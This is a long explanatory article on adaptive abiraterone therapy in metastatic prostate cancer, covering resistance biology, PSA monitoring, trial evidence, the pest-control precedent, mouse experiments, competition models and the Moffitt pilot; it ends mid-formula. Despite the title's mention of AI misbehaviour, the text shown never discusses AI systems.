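# Adaptive therapy trials in metastatic prostate cancer: the evidence, and what it can say about tolerating AI misbehaviour

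## What does adaptive therapy treat, and what does it replace?

Adaptive therapy is a way of scheduling cancer drugs in which the doctor switches treatment on and off, or raises and lowers the dose, according to how much tumour the patient has. This is meant to keep some drug-sensitive cancer cells alive to compete with resistant ones. The best-known trial began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida and tested the approach with the drug abiraterone in men with metastatic prostate cancer (cancer that has spread beyond the prostate, usually to bone). Treatment at that stage can delay the disease but not cure it. Adaptive therapy would use the same drug but replace the standard schedule, continuous dosing, in which the patient takes the full dose every day until the disease progresses.

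### Testosterone and castration resistance

Prostate cells, healthy or cancerous, grow in response to androgens, the male sex hormones, of which testosterone is the most familiar. An androgen binds to a protein in the cell, the androgen receptor, which then switches on genes that drive growth. The testicles make almost all of the body's testosterone and the adrenal glands make a little. Some prostate cancers also acquire the ability to make their own, as the US National Cancer Institute explains in *What are male sex hormones?*

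Androgen deprivation, the first treatment for metastatic disease, cuts off the supply of testosterone from the testicles. A surgeon can remove the testicles, which lowers testosterone in the blood by 90% to 95%, or the patient can take a drug that acts on the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. One common type of drug imitates the hormone that normally prompts the pituitary to stimulate the testicles. A constant high level of this drug causes a brief surge of testosterone, then makes the pituitary stop stimulating the testicles. Doctors call both methods castration, though the drug version is usually reversible. A cancer that responds to either method is called castration-sensitive.

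The response rarely lasts. *Advances in Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2025) reports that resistance usually develops after 18 to 36 months. The European Association of Urology (EAU) tells doctors in its 2026 guidelines to confirm that testosterone is below 50 nanograms per decilitre before they diagnose castration-resistant cancer, because a tumour that grows at higher levels may simply be responding to the hormone.

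The term "castration-resistant" is slightly misleading, because most of these tumours still depend on the androgen receptor. Sim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Reprogramming the Evolution of High-Risk Prostate Cancer*, review how cancer cells survive a shortage of androgen. Some carry extra copies of the receptor gene and respond to traces of the hormone. Others have a shortened receptor that stays active without the hormone, or make more of the enzyme CYP17A1 and produce androgens inside the tumour. A minority stop using the receptor altogether. One man can have several of these kinds of cell at once. In an autopsy series that Sim and colleagues cite, the receptor drove 85% of castration-resistant tumours before abiraterone and similar drugs arrived, and a smaller majority afterwards. They describe the process as Darwinian, because sustained treatment selects for resistant cells that were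 already present and for others that arise later.

### Abiraterone

Abiraterone blocks CYP17A1, an enzyme that the testicles, adrenal glands and prostate tumours use to make the raw materials of testosterone. Androgen deprivation stops this production only in the testicles, whereas abiraterone also stops it in the adrenal glands and the tumour, according to its 2019 FDA-approved label. The standard dose is 1,000 mg once a day. Blocking the enzyme can raise the output of other adrenal hormones, which increase blood pressure, lower potassium and cause swelling, so men also take the steroid prednisone to limit these effects.

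Men on abiraterone continue androgen deprivation throughout, so a man who pauses abiraterone, as in the Moffitt pilot, is still castrated and regains only the androgens made by his adrenal glands and his tumour. Abiraterone's average half-life in the blood is about 12 hours, so nearly all of it is gone within three days of the last tablet.

### PSA as a measure of the tumour

To match treatment to a tumour, a doctor needs to measure the tumour often. In prostate cancer, doctors usually do this by testing the blood for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cells release. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but the single number it gives is only a rough measure of the tumour.

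*Acquired resistance to molecularly targeted therapies for cancer* (2025) lists the PSA gene among those that the androgen receptor switches on directly. The PSA level in the blood therefore depends both on how many cancer cells there are and on how active the receptor is inside them, and abiraterone can lower both. If PSA halves after some weeks on the drug, part of the fall may come from cells that have died and part from living cells that have stopped making the protein, and the blood test cannot separate the two. PSA can also understate the cancer's growth, because cells that no longer use the receptor can multiply while adding little to PSA, and abiraterone does not suppress them.

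The FDA notes in the abiraterone label that nobody has shown that PSA changes track clinical benefit in individual patients. The Prostate Cancer Working Group 4 sets standards for trials in the disease. Its 2026 recommendations, *Trial Design and Objectives for Patients With Prostate Cancer*, advise against changing treatment on a blood marker alone, which is more or less what PSA-guided adaptive therapy does. They also call for at least two consecutive confirming measurements before anyone calls a rise or a fall, and warn that, with the newer hormonal drugs, a cancer can advance on scans before PSA rises, or without any rise.

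Across groups of patients, PSA predicts outcomes well. OncLive's *New Biomarker-Driven Regimens Prompt Debate Over Treatment Intensification in Advanced Prostate Cancer* (2026) cites a trial of a related drug, darolutamide, in which men whose PSA fell below 0.2 nanograms per millilitre progressed on scans, or died, at about a tenth of the rate of the other men. But those men may have done well because their tumours contained few resistant cells to begin with. If so, their low PSA was a sign of a favourable tumour, and treating the other men more intensively to lower their PSA would not help them.

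### Why continuous dosing is the default

The habit of giving the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) comes from chemotherapy. In *Oncologists, advocates, FDA call for an end to MTD*, a 2022 article in The Cancer Letter, the oncologist Richard Goldberg traces it to the founders of his field, who tried to kill as many cancer cells as possible by giving as much drug as a patient could recover from. Early trials looked for the highest tolerable dose, later trials tested that dose, and regulators approved drugs at that dose. The FDA has since pressed companies to look for better doses before approval.

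That argument is mostly about the size of the dose, while adaptive therapy is about its timing. The Cancer Letter reports that in 2019 an influential US guideline incorporated evidence that a quarter of the standard abiraterone dose works as well as the full dose. The men in that study took the smaller dose with food, which can greatly increase absorption, but they took it every day, so their dosing was still continuous.

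Continuous treatment has a sound rationale, because a dead cell cannot divide or give rise to resistant descendants. Sim and colleagues treat resistance as an evolutionary problem and conclude that delaying it requires killing as many tumour cells as possible early on. The Moffitt team starts from the same biology but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) argue that full dosing until progression lets resistant cells grow faster by removing their competitors, an effect they call competitive release.

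### What continuous abiraterone achieves

The benchmark for continuous abiraterone in men like those in the pilot is COU-AA-302, a phase 3 trial (a large, late-stage test against existing treatment). In *Abiraterone in metastatic prostate cancer without previous chemotherapy*, Ryan, Smith and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,088 men to abiraterone or a placebo, each with prednisone. Neither the men nor their doctors knew who was taking which. All the men had castration-resistant metastatic cancer, few or no symptoms, and no spread to organs such as the liver, and all stayed on androgen deprivation.

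| Outcome | Median with abiraterone | Median with placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA progression | 11.1 months | 5.6 months | 0.49 |
| Progression on scans, or death | 16.5 months | 8.3 months | 0.53 |
| Death from any cause (final analysis) | 34.7 months | 30.3 months | 0.81 |

The PSA figures come from The ASCO Post's *Abiraterone Benefits Patients with Metastatic Prostate Cancer* and the final survival figures from the FDA label.

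Time to progression is the time from the start of treatment until scans show that the cancer has advanced. In COU-AA-302, that meant at least two confirmed new bone lesions or soft-tissue tumours growing beyond a set limit. The trial measured radiographic progression-free survival, which also counts death as an event. The median of 16.5 months means that, by the trial's estimate, half the men had progressed or died by then.

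PSA progression has a separate definition. *Enzalutamide Versus Abiraterone plus Prednisolone Before Chemotherapy for Castration-resistant Prostate Cancer*, a later randomised trial, gives the usual one for a man whose PSA has fallen: a rise of at least 25%, and of at least 2 nanograms per millilitre, above the lowest value, confirmed by a second test at least three weeks later. A man on adaptive therapy can meet this definition while his treatment is going to plan, because his doctors deliberately let his PSA climb during a break. A trial of adaptive therapy therefore needs a different rule for PSA, and scans make the fairer comparison. Even in COU-AA-302, men with a rising PSA continued treatment until scans or symptoms worsened.

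Overall survival is the time from random assignment to death from any cause. The Working Group calls it the gold standard. Measuring it requires no judgement about a scan, and it reflects both the harm and the good a treatment does. However, it takes years to measure, and later treatments obscure the effect of the one being tested. In COU-AA-302, 44% of the placebo group later took abiraterone, which probably narrowed the difference in survival between the groups. An interim analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.75 but missed its strict threshold for significance. The difference became statistically significant only in the final analysis, after 741 deaths.

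The hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups reach an outcome, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 0.53 means that, among men still alive without progression, those on abiraterone progressed or died at about half the rate of those on placebo. The 0.53 is an estimate, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.45 to 0.62. The method for building such an interval would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial.

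The width depends mainly on how many patients have reached the outcome, far less on how many enrolled. For two groups of equal size, one finds the limits approximately by dividing and multiplying the hazard ratio by

e^(3.92/√d)

where d is the number of events. An earlier analysis of COU-AA-302 had 401 events and a hazard ratio of 0.425. The formula gives 0.35 to 0.52, almost exactly the interval in the FDA label. With 33 events, the most that a comparison as small as the Moffitt one could supply, the same ratio would come with an interval from about 0.21 to 0.84. That covers everything from a spectacular treatment to a modest one.

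COU-AA-302 shows that abiraterone is better than no abiraterone. A new schedule has to improve on the trial's medians of 11.1 and 16.5 months, which Zhang and colleagues used as a historical comparison. Because the trial did not compare continuous abiraterone with abiraterone in cycles, those medians are not evidence that daily dosing is the best schedule.

### What random assignment adds

If men on a new schedule last longer than men in an older trial, the schedule may be better, or the men may have been fitter to begin with, with cancers caught earlier by more sensitive scans. Their doctors may also have more drugs to offer afterwards. Researchers can adjust only for differences that someone has recorded. Random assignment protects against both recorded and unrecorded differences between the groups, because chance alone decides who gets which treatment. The groups can still differ by chance,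 especially when they are small, but a confidence interval accounts for that error. It doesn't account for the bias that can arise when someone chooses which patients get a treatment, or when patients choose it themselves.

STAMPEDE, a long-running programme of trials in Britain and Switzerland, gives a sense of how large this problem is. *Abiraterone acetate plus prednisolone with or without enzalutamide* (Attard, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports on two of its trials, which recruited one after the other at the same hospitals under the same entry rules. Median survival was 45.7 months in the first trial's control group, who joined between 2011 and 2014, and 51.8 months in the second's, who joined between 2014 and 2016. Chance or better care, including the chemotherapy that the later protocol allowed, could explain the six-month difference. A researcher who had given the later group an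 ineffective new drug and compared them with the earlier group might have credited the drug with the improvement.

### How standard care has moved since 2015

When the Moffitt pilot opened, men usually received androgen deprivation alone, then abiraterone or a similar drug once the cancer had become resistant. Doctors now give both from the start. The STAMPEDE abiraterone trial included 1,003 men with metastatic disease who were beginning androgen deprivation. Their median survival was 76.6 months with abiraterone and 45.7 months without it (hazard ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.73). In LATITUDE, a trial of 1,199 men with newly diagnosed high-risk disease, the medians were 53.3 and 36.5 months.

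In its 2026 guidelines, the EAU therefore tells doctors not to offer androgen deprivation alone to men whose cancer has already spread at diagnosis, provided they are fit enough for additional treatment, willing to accept the side effects and likely to live at least a year. It recommends continuous androgen deprivation plus abiraterone or a related drug, with chemotherapy as well for some men. It also advises, less firmly, against following one drug of this class with another.

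Patients like those in the pilot, who have castration-resistant cancer but have not yet taken abiraterone, have therefore become less common. The oncologist Zin Myint made the same point at a 2026 workshop, reported by OncLive, about a recent trial in men whose cancer had become resistant without such a drug, and questioned how far its results apply to current practice. Such patients still exist. Christopher Sweeney told the EAU's 2026 congress, as UroToday reported, that many patients outside trials, especially the old and frail, still receive androgen deprivation alone.

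For most new patients, though, the question is now whether to interrupt abiraterone while the cancer is still castration-sensitive. Interrupting it then risks more, because continuous treatment has added well over a year to median survival in that setting, compared with about four months in COU-AA-302. The OncLive panel called the length of treatment the field's central open question, and one member pointed to early data on stopping these drugs after a deep response. Adaptive therapy would instead stop them much sooner, while many sensitive cells remain.

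## Why would leaving drug-sensitive cells alive hold back resistant ones?

Stopping treatment early leaves sensitive cells alive to compete with resistant ones for the same limited nutrients and space. Each surviving sensitive cell takes up room that a resistant cell could otherwise fill. Robert Gatenby, who builds mathematical models of cancer at Moffitt, borrowed the idea of exploiting this competition from farming. He proposed it in a research paper, "Adaptive Therapy", and a short essay in Nature, *A change of strategy in the war on cancer* (2009).

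### The precedent in pest control

In 1914 the entomologist Axel Melander described a site in Washington State where more than 90% of an insect pest, the San Jose scale, survived a sulphur-lime spray. According to *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition*, Melander suggested switching to another spray but foresaw that some insects would resist several sprays. As an alternative, he proposed spraying less aggressively so that sensitive insects would survive and breed with resistant ones.

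Pest managers later turned this restraint into a method. *Resistance Management for Cancer* (Seyedi, Harris and colleagues, 2024) dates the method to 1959, when researchers proposed "integrated control", a mix of biological, spatial and chemical tactics to keep pests below the level at which they do economic harm. Managers monitor the pest continuously and leave it alone until it passes a set threshold.

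Gatenby's example in Project Syndicate's *Does curing cancer kill patients* is the diamondback moth. By the late 1980s, some strains resisted every known insecticide. Most farmers gave up on eradication and now spray only when an infestation passes a threshold. Gatenby described another version in an interview quoted in *Medicine and evolution, part 12* (2009) on Respectful Insolence, a cancer researcher's blog. A farmer sprays three-quarters of a field, and sensitive insects from the unsprayed quarter then spread back out and keep resistant ones from taking over.

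Pest managers call the unsprayed quarter a refuge, and it works partly through interbreeding. According to *Utility and challenges of using whole‐genome resequencing*, refuges work best when resistance is a disadvantage in the absence of pesticide and when it is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive spraying. When a resistant insect mates with a sensitive one from the refuge, their offspring have only one copy, so the pesticide kills them. Cancer cells reproduce by dividing and rarely mix their genes, so only the competition between sensitive and resistant individuals carries over to tumours.

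Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from oncology* that nobody has tested refuges in a randomised field experiment lasting several years. The best evidence comes from comparing areas with and without refuges, and resistance appeared later, or not at all, where farmers used them. A strategy that relies on resistance being a disadvantage may work better in tumours than in insects. Insects, unlike tumour cells, mix their genes when they reproduce, so a resistant insect can more easily acquire a second mutation that cancels the disadvantage of the first.

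### Selection, competitive release and regrowth

Before treatment, a tumour often contains a few resistant cells among many sensitive ones. Gatenby infers from their rarity that resistant cells compete poorly with sensitive ones, because resistance uses energy. A resistant cell may pump the drug out, repair its DNA faster or activate alternative growth signals, which leaves less energy for dividing. *Exploiting evolutionary principles to prolong tumor control* (Enriquez-Navas, Kam and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that cells with one type of drug pump can use up to a third of their energy supply on it. The resulting disadvantage when the drug is absent is called the cost of resistance.

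Continuous dosing reverses the balance by selecting for resistant cells, which would happen even if the two kinds of cell didn't affect each other. But they compete for nutrients and space, so once the sensitive cells are gone, the resistant cells also multiply faster than before. This additional effect is called competitive release, and it may happen when the tumour is at its smallest and PSA is at its lowest.

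Pausing treatment is meant to reverse the drug's selection for resistant cells. Without the drug both kinds of cell grow, but the sensitive cells start from larger numbers and have a competitive advantage, so they take most of the room that treatment opened up. When the tumour returns to its original size, its composition is nearly the same as before, and the same drug works again. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues expected the resistant population to end each cycle slightly larger than it began. On that view, adaptive therapy still fails eventually, but later than continuous dosing.

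How much fitness a cancer cell loses by becoming resistant remains uncertain. In *Lessons from applied ecology*, another paper from 2009, Gatenby and two colleagues argued that this loss decides the long-term outcome of treatment, but that it is very small if the cell merely breaks the drug down faster or switches to a spare growth signal.

The Moffitt team had no direct measurement of how much less fit abiraterone-resistant cells are without the drug. In *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if most cells in an untreated tumour are sensitive, sensitive cells must be fitter without the drug. This is reasonable but not certain, since resistant cells could also be rare because they arose recently and have not had time to spread.

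There is better evidence that sensitive cells can suppress resistant ones. In *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025) grew platinum-sensitive ovarian cancer cells in the same dishes as resistant cells descended from them. In a rich growth medium, the two kinds grew independently and the resistant cells increased their share. When the team cut the serum to a twentieth of the usual amount, the sensitive cells slowed the growth of the resistant ones, and more of the resistant cells died. The resistant cells had no such effect on the sensitive ones. Feeding cells with medium from the other culture made no difference, so a secreted substance probably doesn't explain the effect.

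Two more pairs of cell lines behaved similarly. In a fourth pair, competition mainly hurt whichever type was rarer, which would still put resistant cells at a disadvantage while they are a minority. Hockings and colleagues also implanted mixtures of sensitive and resistant cells in mice and gave no drug. After 12 weeks, the share of sensitive cells had risen in every mixed tumour.

Suppression and release also occur in malaria parasites. *Competitive suppression and release in artemisinin-resistant Plasmodium falciparum field isolates* describes a pairing in which a sensitive strain held back a resistant one when no drug was present, and the resistant strain took over when researchers added the drug.

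### The animal experiments

Gatenby's team first tested adaptive therapy in computer simulations. According to Respectful Insolence, the maximum tolerated dose produced the best initial response but the largest simulated tumours 1,100 days after treatment began. Simulated tumours on adaptive dosing remained stable for more than 10,000 days.

The team then grew a human ovarian cancer in mice and treated it with carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug. One group received a standard course, which Hockings and colleagues give as three doses of 60 mg per kilogram of body weight, four days apart. The adaptive group started at 50 mg/kg, and the researchers measured each tumour every three days:

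- If the volume had changed by no more than 10%, they gave no drug.
- If the tumour had grown by more than 10%, they repeated the previous dose, and if it grew again they raised the dose by 10 mg/kg.
- If it had shrunk, or had stayed stable for two or more measurements, they lowered the next dose by 10 mg/kg.

They called this rule "a shot in the dark" because they had no earlier results to base it on. On the standard course, the tumours shrank quickly, then grew back and killed the mice. The adaptive schedule did not cure the mice, but they survived for a long time, and controlling their tumours took less and less drug.

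The comparison has a weakness that recurs in later experiments. Mice on standard therapy received only three doses of carboplatin, while those on adaptive therapy could keep receiving it whenever their tumours grew. The result shows that open-ended treatment guided by tumour size can work better than a short fixed course, but it is weak evidence about how adaptive therapy compares with continuous dosing.

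In 2016 Enriquez-Navas and colleagues, also at Moffitt, compared two forms of adaptive therapy using paclitaxel, another chemotherapy drug, in mice implanted with human breast cancer cells. They randomly assigned the mice to treatments and measured the tumours twice a week by MRI.

In the dose-adjusting group, treatment began at 20 mg/kg. The researchers halved the dose when a tumour had shrunk by at least 20% since the last measurement and raised it by 50%, up to a maximum of 20 mg/kg, when the tumour had grown by at least 20%. They gave no drug while a tumour was smaller than 150 cubic millimetres. In the dose-skipping group, every dose was 15 mg/kg, and a mouse received one only if its tumour had grown by at least 25% over the last two measurements.

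The results for an aggressive type of breast cancer, MDA-MB-231, were as follows. The researchers treated a volume of 1,000 cubic millimetres as lethal.

| Treatment | Median time to reach 1,000 mm³ |
|---|---|
| No drug | 75.5 days |
| Standard: 20 mg/kg twice a week for 2.5 weeks | 108.5 days |
| Dose skipping | 109 days |
| Dose adjusting | Not reached: 2 of 12 mice passed the limit within 155 days |

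Dose adjusting also worked in MCF7, a slower-growing breast cancer. Only one dose-adjusted mouse reached the limit, whereas every mouse in the other groups did. In both cancers, the researchers could eventually stop paclitaxel in most of the dose-adjusted mice without the tumours growing back during follow-up.

The failure of dose skipping matters for prostate cancer because the Moffitt pilot also switched a fixed dose on and off. Enriquez-Navas and colleagues found that the aggressive tumours, which doubled in about 20 days without treatment, often grew out of control during a single skipped dose. Dose skipping also failed in the slower breast cancer, even though slower growth gives doctors more time to react. In *To modulate or to skip* (2024), Strobl, Martin and colleagues also found that adjusting the dose worked better than skipping doses when they tested a PARP inhibitor (a drug that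 interferes with DNA repair) in ovarian cancer.

Competition between cells may not explain the success of dose adjusting either. The mice on adjusted doses received more paclitaxel in total than the others, partly because they lived longer and partly because controlling a fast-growing tumour took a lot of drug. Their tumours also developed a better blood supply, which could have delivered the drug more effectively. Enriquez-Navas and colleagues could not track sensitive and resistant cells during treatment, so they could not check whether the sensitive cells were suppressing the resistant ones.

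In 2025, Hockings and colleagues also tested carboplatin on ovarian cancer, using tumours of known composition. They gave only two mice per tumour type the same standard course that Gatenby's team had used, and gave three to five mice a weekly dose that depended on tumour size.

| Tumour at the start | Standard course | Adaptive dosing |
|---|---|---|
| All sensitive cells | Median survival 18.75 weeks | Too few deaths for a median |
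| 80% sensitive, 20% resistant | Median survival 11.25 weeks | Too few deaths for a median |
| All resistant cells | Median survival 5.75 weeks | Longer survival, but all tumours progressed |

Mice with resistant tumours had a median survival of 15.25 weeks when they received no drug, far longer than on the standard course. Competitive release could explain this if the chemotherapy removed a few remaining sensitive cells, but with two mice in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

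Adaptive dosing helped most clearly in tumours that started with only sensitive cells. These tumours had few if any resistant cells to suppress, which suggests that longer treatment accounts for a good part of the benefit. All the mice on adaptive dosing received more carboplatin in total than those on standard dosing, though not more per day, and Hockings and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the extra drug from that of competition in their experiment.

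### Three cell types: the 2017 model

To design a schedule for abiraterone, the Moffitt team had to predict how the mix of cells in a tumour changes on and off the drug. They used the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which ecologists apply to species that share resources. A population on its own grows quickly at first and slows down as it approaches its carrying capacity, the largest number that its surroundings can support. In a mixture, the other populations use up some of that capacity as well. For three cell types, the equation for type i is

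dx_i/dt = r_i x_i [1 − (a_i1 x_1 + a_i2 x_2 + a_i3 x_3) / K_i]

Here x_i is the number of cells of type i, dx_i/dt is how fast that number changes, r_i is the growth rate without crowding, and K_i is the carrying capacity. The competition coefficient a_ij measures how much adding one cell of type j slows the growth of type i, relative to adding one cell of type i, so a_ii is always 1.

The three types differ in where they get their testosterone:

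- **Androgen-dependent cells (T+)** need testosterone but cannot make it. In a castrated man they live on what neighbouring cancer cells produce.
- **Androgen-producing cells (TP)** make their own with the enzyme CYP17A1, and some of it reaches the T+ cells.
- **Androgen-independent cells (T−)** do not need it, so abiraterone has no effect on them.

In the model, abiraterone cuts the carrying capacity of the TP cells from 10,000 to 100. The capacity of the T+ cells depends on the number of TP cells, each of which supports 1.5 T+ cells without the drug and 0.5 with it. The capacity of the T− cells is 10,000 with or without the drug.

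Zhang and colleagues used published research and the judgement of prostate oncologists, rather than measurements from patients, to decide which competition coefficients should be larger than others. They then assigned values from 0.4 to 0.9. Their rules allowed 22 orderings. In 12, the modelled tumour contained no T− cells before abiraterone, and in four it contained a few. In the other six, T− cells made up at least a fifth of the tumour and abiraterone never halved PSA. The pilot required a 50% fall in PSA for entry, so it excluded men whose tumours behaved like that.

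Small changes in the coefficients can determine whether T− cells survive in an untreated tumour. In one of the two patients that the team simulated in detail, the untreated tumour settles at about 6,060 T+ and 7,580 TP cells. Their combined effect on the T− cells is 0.6 × 6,060 + 0.9 × 7,580, or about 10,450, which exceeds the T− capacity of 10,000, so the T− cells die out. In the other patient, slightly different coefficients bring the total to about 9,930, and some T− cells survive.

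In the simulation of the first patient, the tumour was 90% T− by day 4,621 under continuous dosing and by day 4,950 under a preset intermittent schedule with a long initial course. Under adaptive therapy, it never reached 90%. The simulated adaptive schedule used about 1% of the continuous dose. A real patient would need far more, because the model's drug acts and wears off instantly, whereas doctors in the pilot could change treatment only every four weeks.

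The equations also assume that the cell types are mixed, so that every cell competes with every other. Zhang and colleagues thought this assumption was plausible for castration-resistant prostate cancer but possibly wrong for other tumours. In the mice that Hockings and colleagues examined, resistant cells formed small clusters within the sensitive tissue, so many of a resistant cell's nearest competitors would be other resistant cells.

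### Two cell types: the 2022 model

For their analysis after the pilot, Zhang and colleagues combined the T+ and TP cells into a single sensitive population, because abiraterone suppresses both. The T− cells became the resistant population. The model then has two equations:

dS/dt = β r_S S [1 − (S + α_SR R) / (10,000 − 9,000Λ)]

dR/dt = β r_R R [1 − (R + αS) / 10,000]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
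| S, R | Numbers of sensitive and resistant cells |
| dS/dt, dR/dt | Change in those numbers per day |
| r_S, r_R | Growth rates of sensitive and resistant cells without crowding |
| β | A scaling factor that applies to both growth rates |
| α | Competition coefficient for the effect of sensitive cells on resistant ones |
| α_SR | The same for the effect of resistant cells on sensitive ones, fixed at 1 |
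| Λ | 1 while the patient takes abiraterone, 0 during a pause |

The carrying capacity is 10,000 in arbitrary units, so S = 4,000 means sensitive cells fill 40% of the available room. Abiraterone lowers the sensitive cells' capacity to 1,000. In the model, every cell makes the same amount of PSA, so PSA rises and falls with S + R.

The growth of the resistant cells depends on the bracket in the second equation. If it is positive they multiply, and if it is negative they decline. Take a tumour with 4,000 sensitive and 200 resistant cells:

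- With α = 0.8, the bracket is 1 − (200 + 3,200)/10,000 = 0.66, and the resistant cells grow.
- With α = 2, it is 1 − (200 + 8,000)/10,000 = 0.18, and they grow slowly.
- With α = 6, it is 1 − (200 + 24,000)/10,000 = −1.42, and they shrink.

Only α differs between the three cases. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model, with an uncrowded growth rate for resistant cells of about 1.2% a day. At that rate and with these brackets, the number of resistant cells would double in about 87 days if α were 0.8, double in about 317 days if it were 2, and halve in about 40 days if it were 6.

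With no sensitive cells, the bracket would be 0.98. Sensitive cells therefore slow the resistant ones somewhat even when α is below 1, but they can make the resistant population shrink only if αS exceeds 10,000 − R. In this example, that takes 4,900 sensitive cells when α is 2 and about 1,630 when α is 6. When α is 0.8, it would take 12,250, more than the tumour can hold.

The value of α also affects how long adaptive therapy can control the cancer. Before the pilot, the team assumed a ratio of about 2 between the two competition coefficients, and their simulations predicted that treatment would fail after 2 to 20 cycles. With α at 6, the value they later fitted to patients' PSA records, the resistant population nearly disappears after three or four well-timed cycles, and control could in theory last indefinitely.

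### Why the drug has to stop early

Under continuous treatment, the model reproduces competitive release. The number of sensitive cells falls towards 1,000 minus the number of resistant cells, which is about 800 in the example. At this level the bracket for the resistant cells is positive even when α is 6, so they start to multiply and take up more of the sensitive cells' reduced capacity. Once there are more than 1,000 resistant cells, the sensitive population can only shrink, and the resistant cells eventually make up the whole tumour.

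The next table shows the value of the bracket at different points during treatment of the same tumour, with the number of resistant cells fixed at 200 for simplicity.

| Stage of treatment | Sensitive cells | α = 0.8 | α = 2 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 4,000 | 0.66 | 0.18 | −1.42 |
| PSA down 20% | 3,160 | 0.73 | 0.35 | −0.92 |
| PSA down 50% | 1,900 | 0.83 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
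| Sensitive cells at their lowest | 800 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

In every column, the resistant cells do better the longer treatment continues. When α is 6, they are barely declining when PSA has halved, and they begin to grow once it has fallen by about 56%, so a doctor who stops a few weeks late could lose the benefit. A tumour that starts closer to its carrying capacity would leave more margin, because the resistant cells' growth depends on how many sensitive cells remain, not on the percentage by which PSA has fallen. The figures also depend on how strongly the drug acts. Xie and colleagues assume that abiraterone cuts the sensitive cells' capacity by 95%, where Zhang and colleagues assumed 90%, and this alone would raise the last figure in the table from 0.50 to 0.80.

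The Moffitt team's own simulations gave the same ranking. Stopping abiraterone after a 20% fall in PSA controlled the tumour for longer than stopping after a 50% fall, and with an 80% fall control was lost sooner. The team chose 50% for the pilot as a compromise, because a lower threshold would have required more frequent tests and clinic visits. In the simulations, restarting abiraterone late did little harm, but stopping it late often shortened the time to progression considerably.

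## What did the Moffitt abiraterone pilot do, and what did it find?

The pilot applied the 50% rule to men who were already taking abiraterone as ordinary treatment. Every man who joined followed the adaptive schedule. The main aim was to find out how many men who had responded to abiraterone would still respond after two rounds of stopping and restarting it. Time to progression was a secondary measure, although it became the result the trial is known for. For comparison, the team used the records of a contemporaneous cohort of 16 other Moffitt patients who took abiraterone continuously.

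### Who could join

A man could join only after abiraterone had lowered his PSA by at least 50%, according to the registered criteria in the National Cancer Institute's *Adaptive Abiraterone Therapy for Metastatic Castration Resistant Prostate Cancer*. His testosterone had to be below 50 nanograms per decilitre, and he had to be able to look after himself and be up for more than half of the day. He also had to have few or no symptoms, which ruled out anyone taking opioids for cancer pain. Men with cancer in the liver or brain, uncontrolled high blood pressure or serious heart disease could not take part.

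The registered criteria also excluded men who had taken ketoconazole, an older drug that blocks CYP17A1, but Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they allowed it. The discrepancy probably made no difference, because the only drug any of the men had received for castration-resistant cancer before abiraterone was sipuleucel-T, an immune therapy.

According to a copy of the trial's registration on Veeva, a clinical-trials website, the team planned to enrol 10 black and 15 non-black men and to describe the two groups' outcomes separately. It enrolled fewer than 25 men, and the 2022 paper reports them as a single group.

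### Life on the protocol

Dean Spath was one of the first to take part. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *Controlling Cancer with Evolution* (2016), surgeons removed his prostate after a diagnosis in 2001, and for nearly a decade his tests were clear. In 2011 his PSA rose and a malignant spot appeared on one rib. He had radiation, injections to suppress testosterone and an immune therapy, but the cancer persisted. For a man like him, the adaptive schedule worked as follows:

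1. He takes 1,000 mg of abiraterone once a day and 5 mg of prednisone twice a day until his PSA is less than half of what it was before abiraterone.
2. He stops abiraterone, and either stops prednisone or tapers it off. He continues androgen deprivation throughout, unless surgeons have removed his testicles.
3. He visits the clinic every four to six weeks for a PSA test and other blood tests. Every 12 weeks he has a bone scan and a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis.
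4. When his PSA is back at its level before abiraterone, he restarts both drugs. This completes one cycle.
5. When his PSA has again fallen by more than half, he stops again.

If a patient's PSA no longer fell by half after a restart, he stayed on abiraterone without further breaks until scans showed progression. If scans showed progression during a break, he stayed in the trial and went back on the drug until his tumours had shrunk, and could then return to cycling. He left the trial only if scans showed progression, or his general condition worsened, while he was taking abiraterone.

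In practice, treatment breaks often began late. The team wanted scans to confirm that the tumour had shrunk or held steady before a man stopped treatment. PSA results came roughly monthly, but scans and doctor's appointments came only every three or four months. Zhang and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that some men therefore stayed on the drug for weeks or months after their PSA had crossed the 50% threshold, even when it was below 10% of its starting value.

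Accounts of the pilot also differ on when treatment resumed. In both of the team's main papers, men restarted when their PSA returned to its original level, as in step 4. The Last Word on Nothing and the registration on Veeva give a rise of at least 50%. *Budget Impact of Adaptive Abiraterone Therapy for Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer* (Mason, Burkett and colleagues, 2020) gives a third rule, in which men restarted once their PSA rose back above the 50% threshold. A man whose PSA was 20 before abiraterone and 8 when he stopped would restart at 20 under the first rule, at 12 under the second (if the rise counts from the level at which he stopped) and at 10 under the third. The first rule gives the sensitive cells by far the most time to grow back.

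### One man's cycles

Patient 1012 had cancer in his bones and a PSA of only 4.17 nanograms per millilitre before starting abiraterone. Under the published rule, he would stop the drug once his PSA fell below about 2.1 and restart it at 4.17. He was still cycling on and off the drug after more than 1,800 days (about five years).

Zhang and colleagues fitted a growth curve to his PSA in each of six periods off the drug. The curve has the form

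PSA(t) = PSA(0) × e^(rt)

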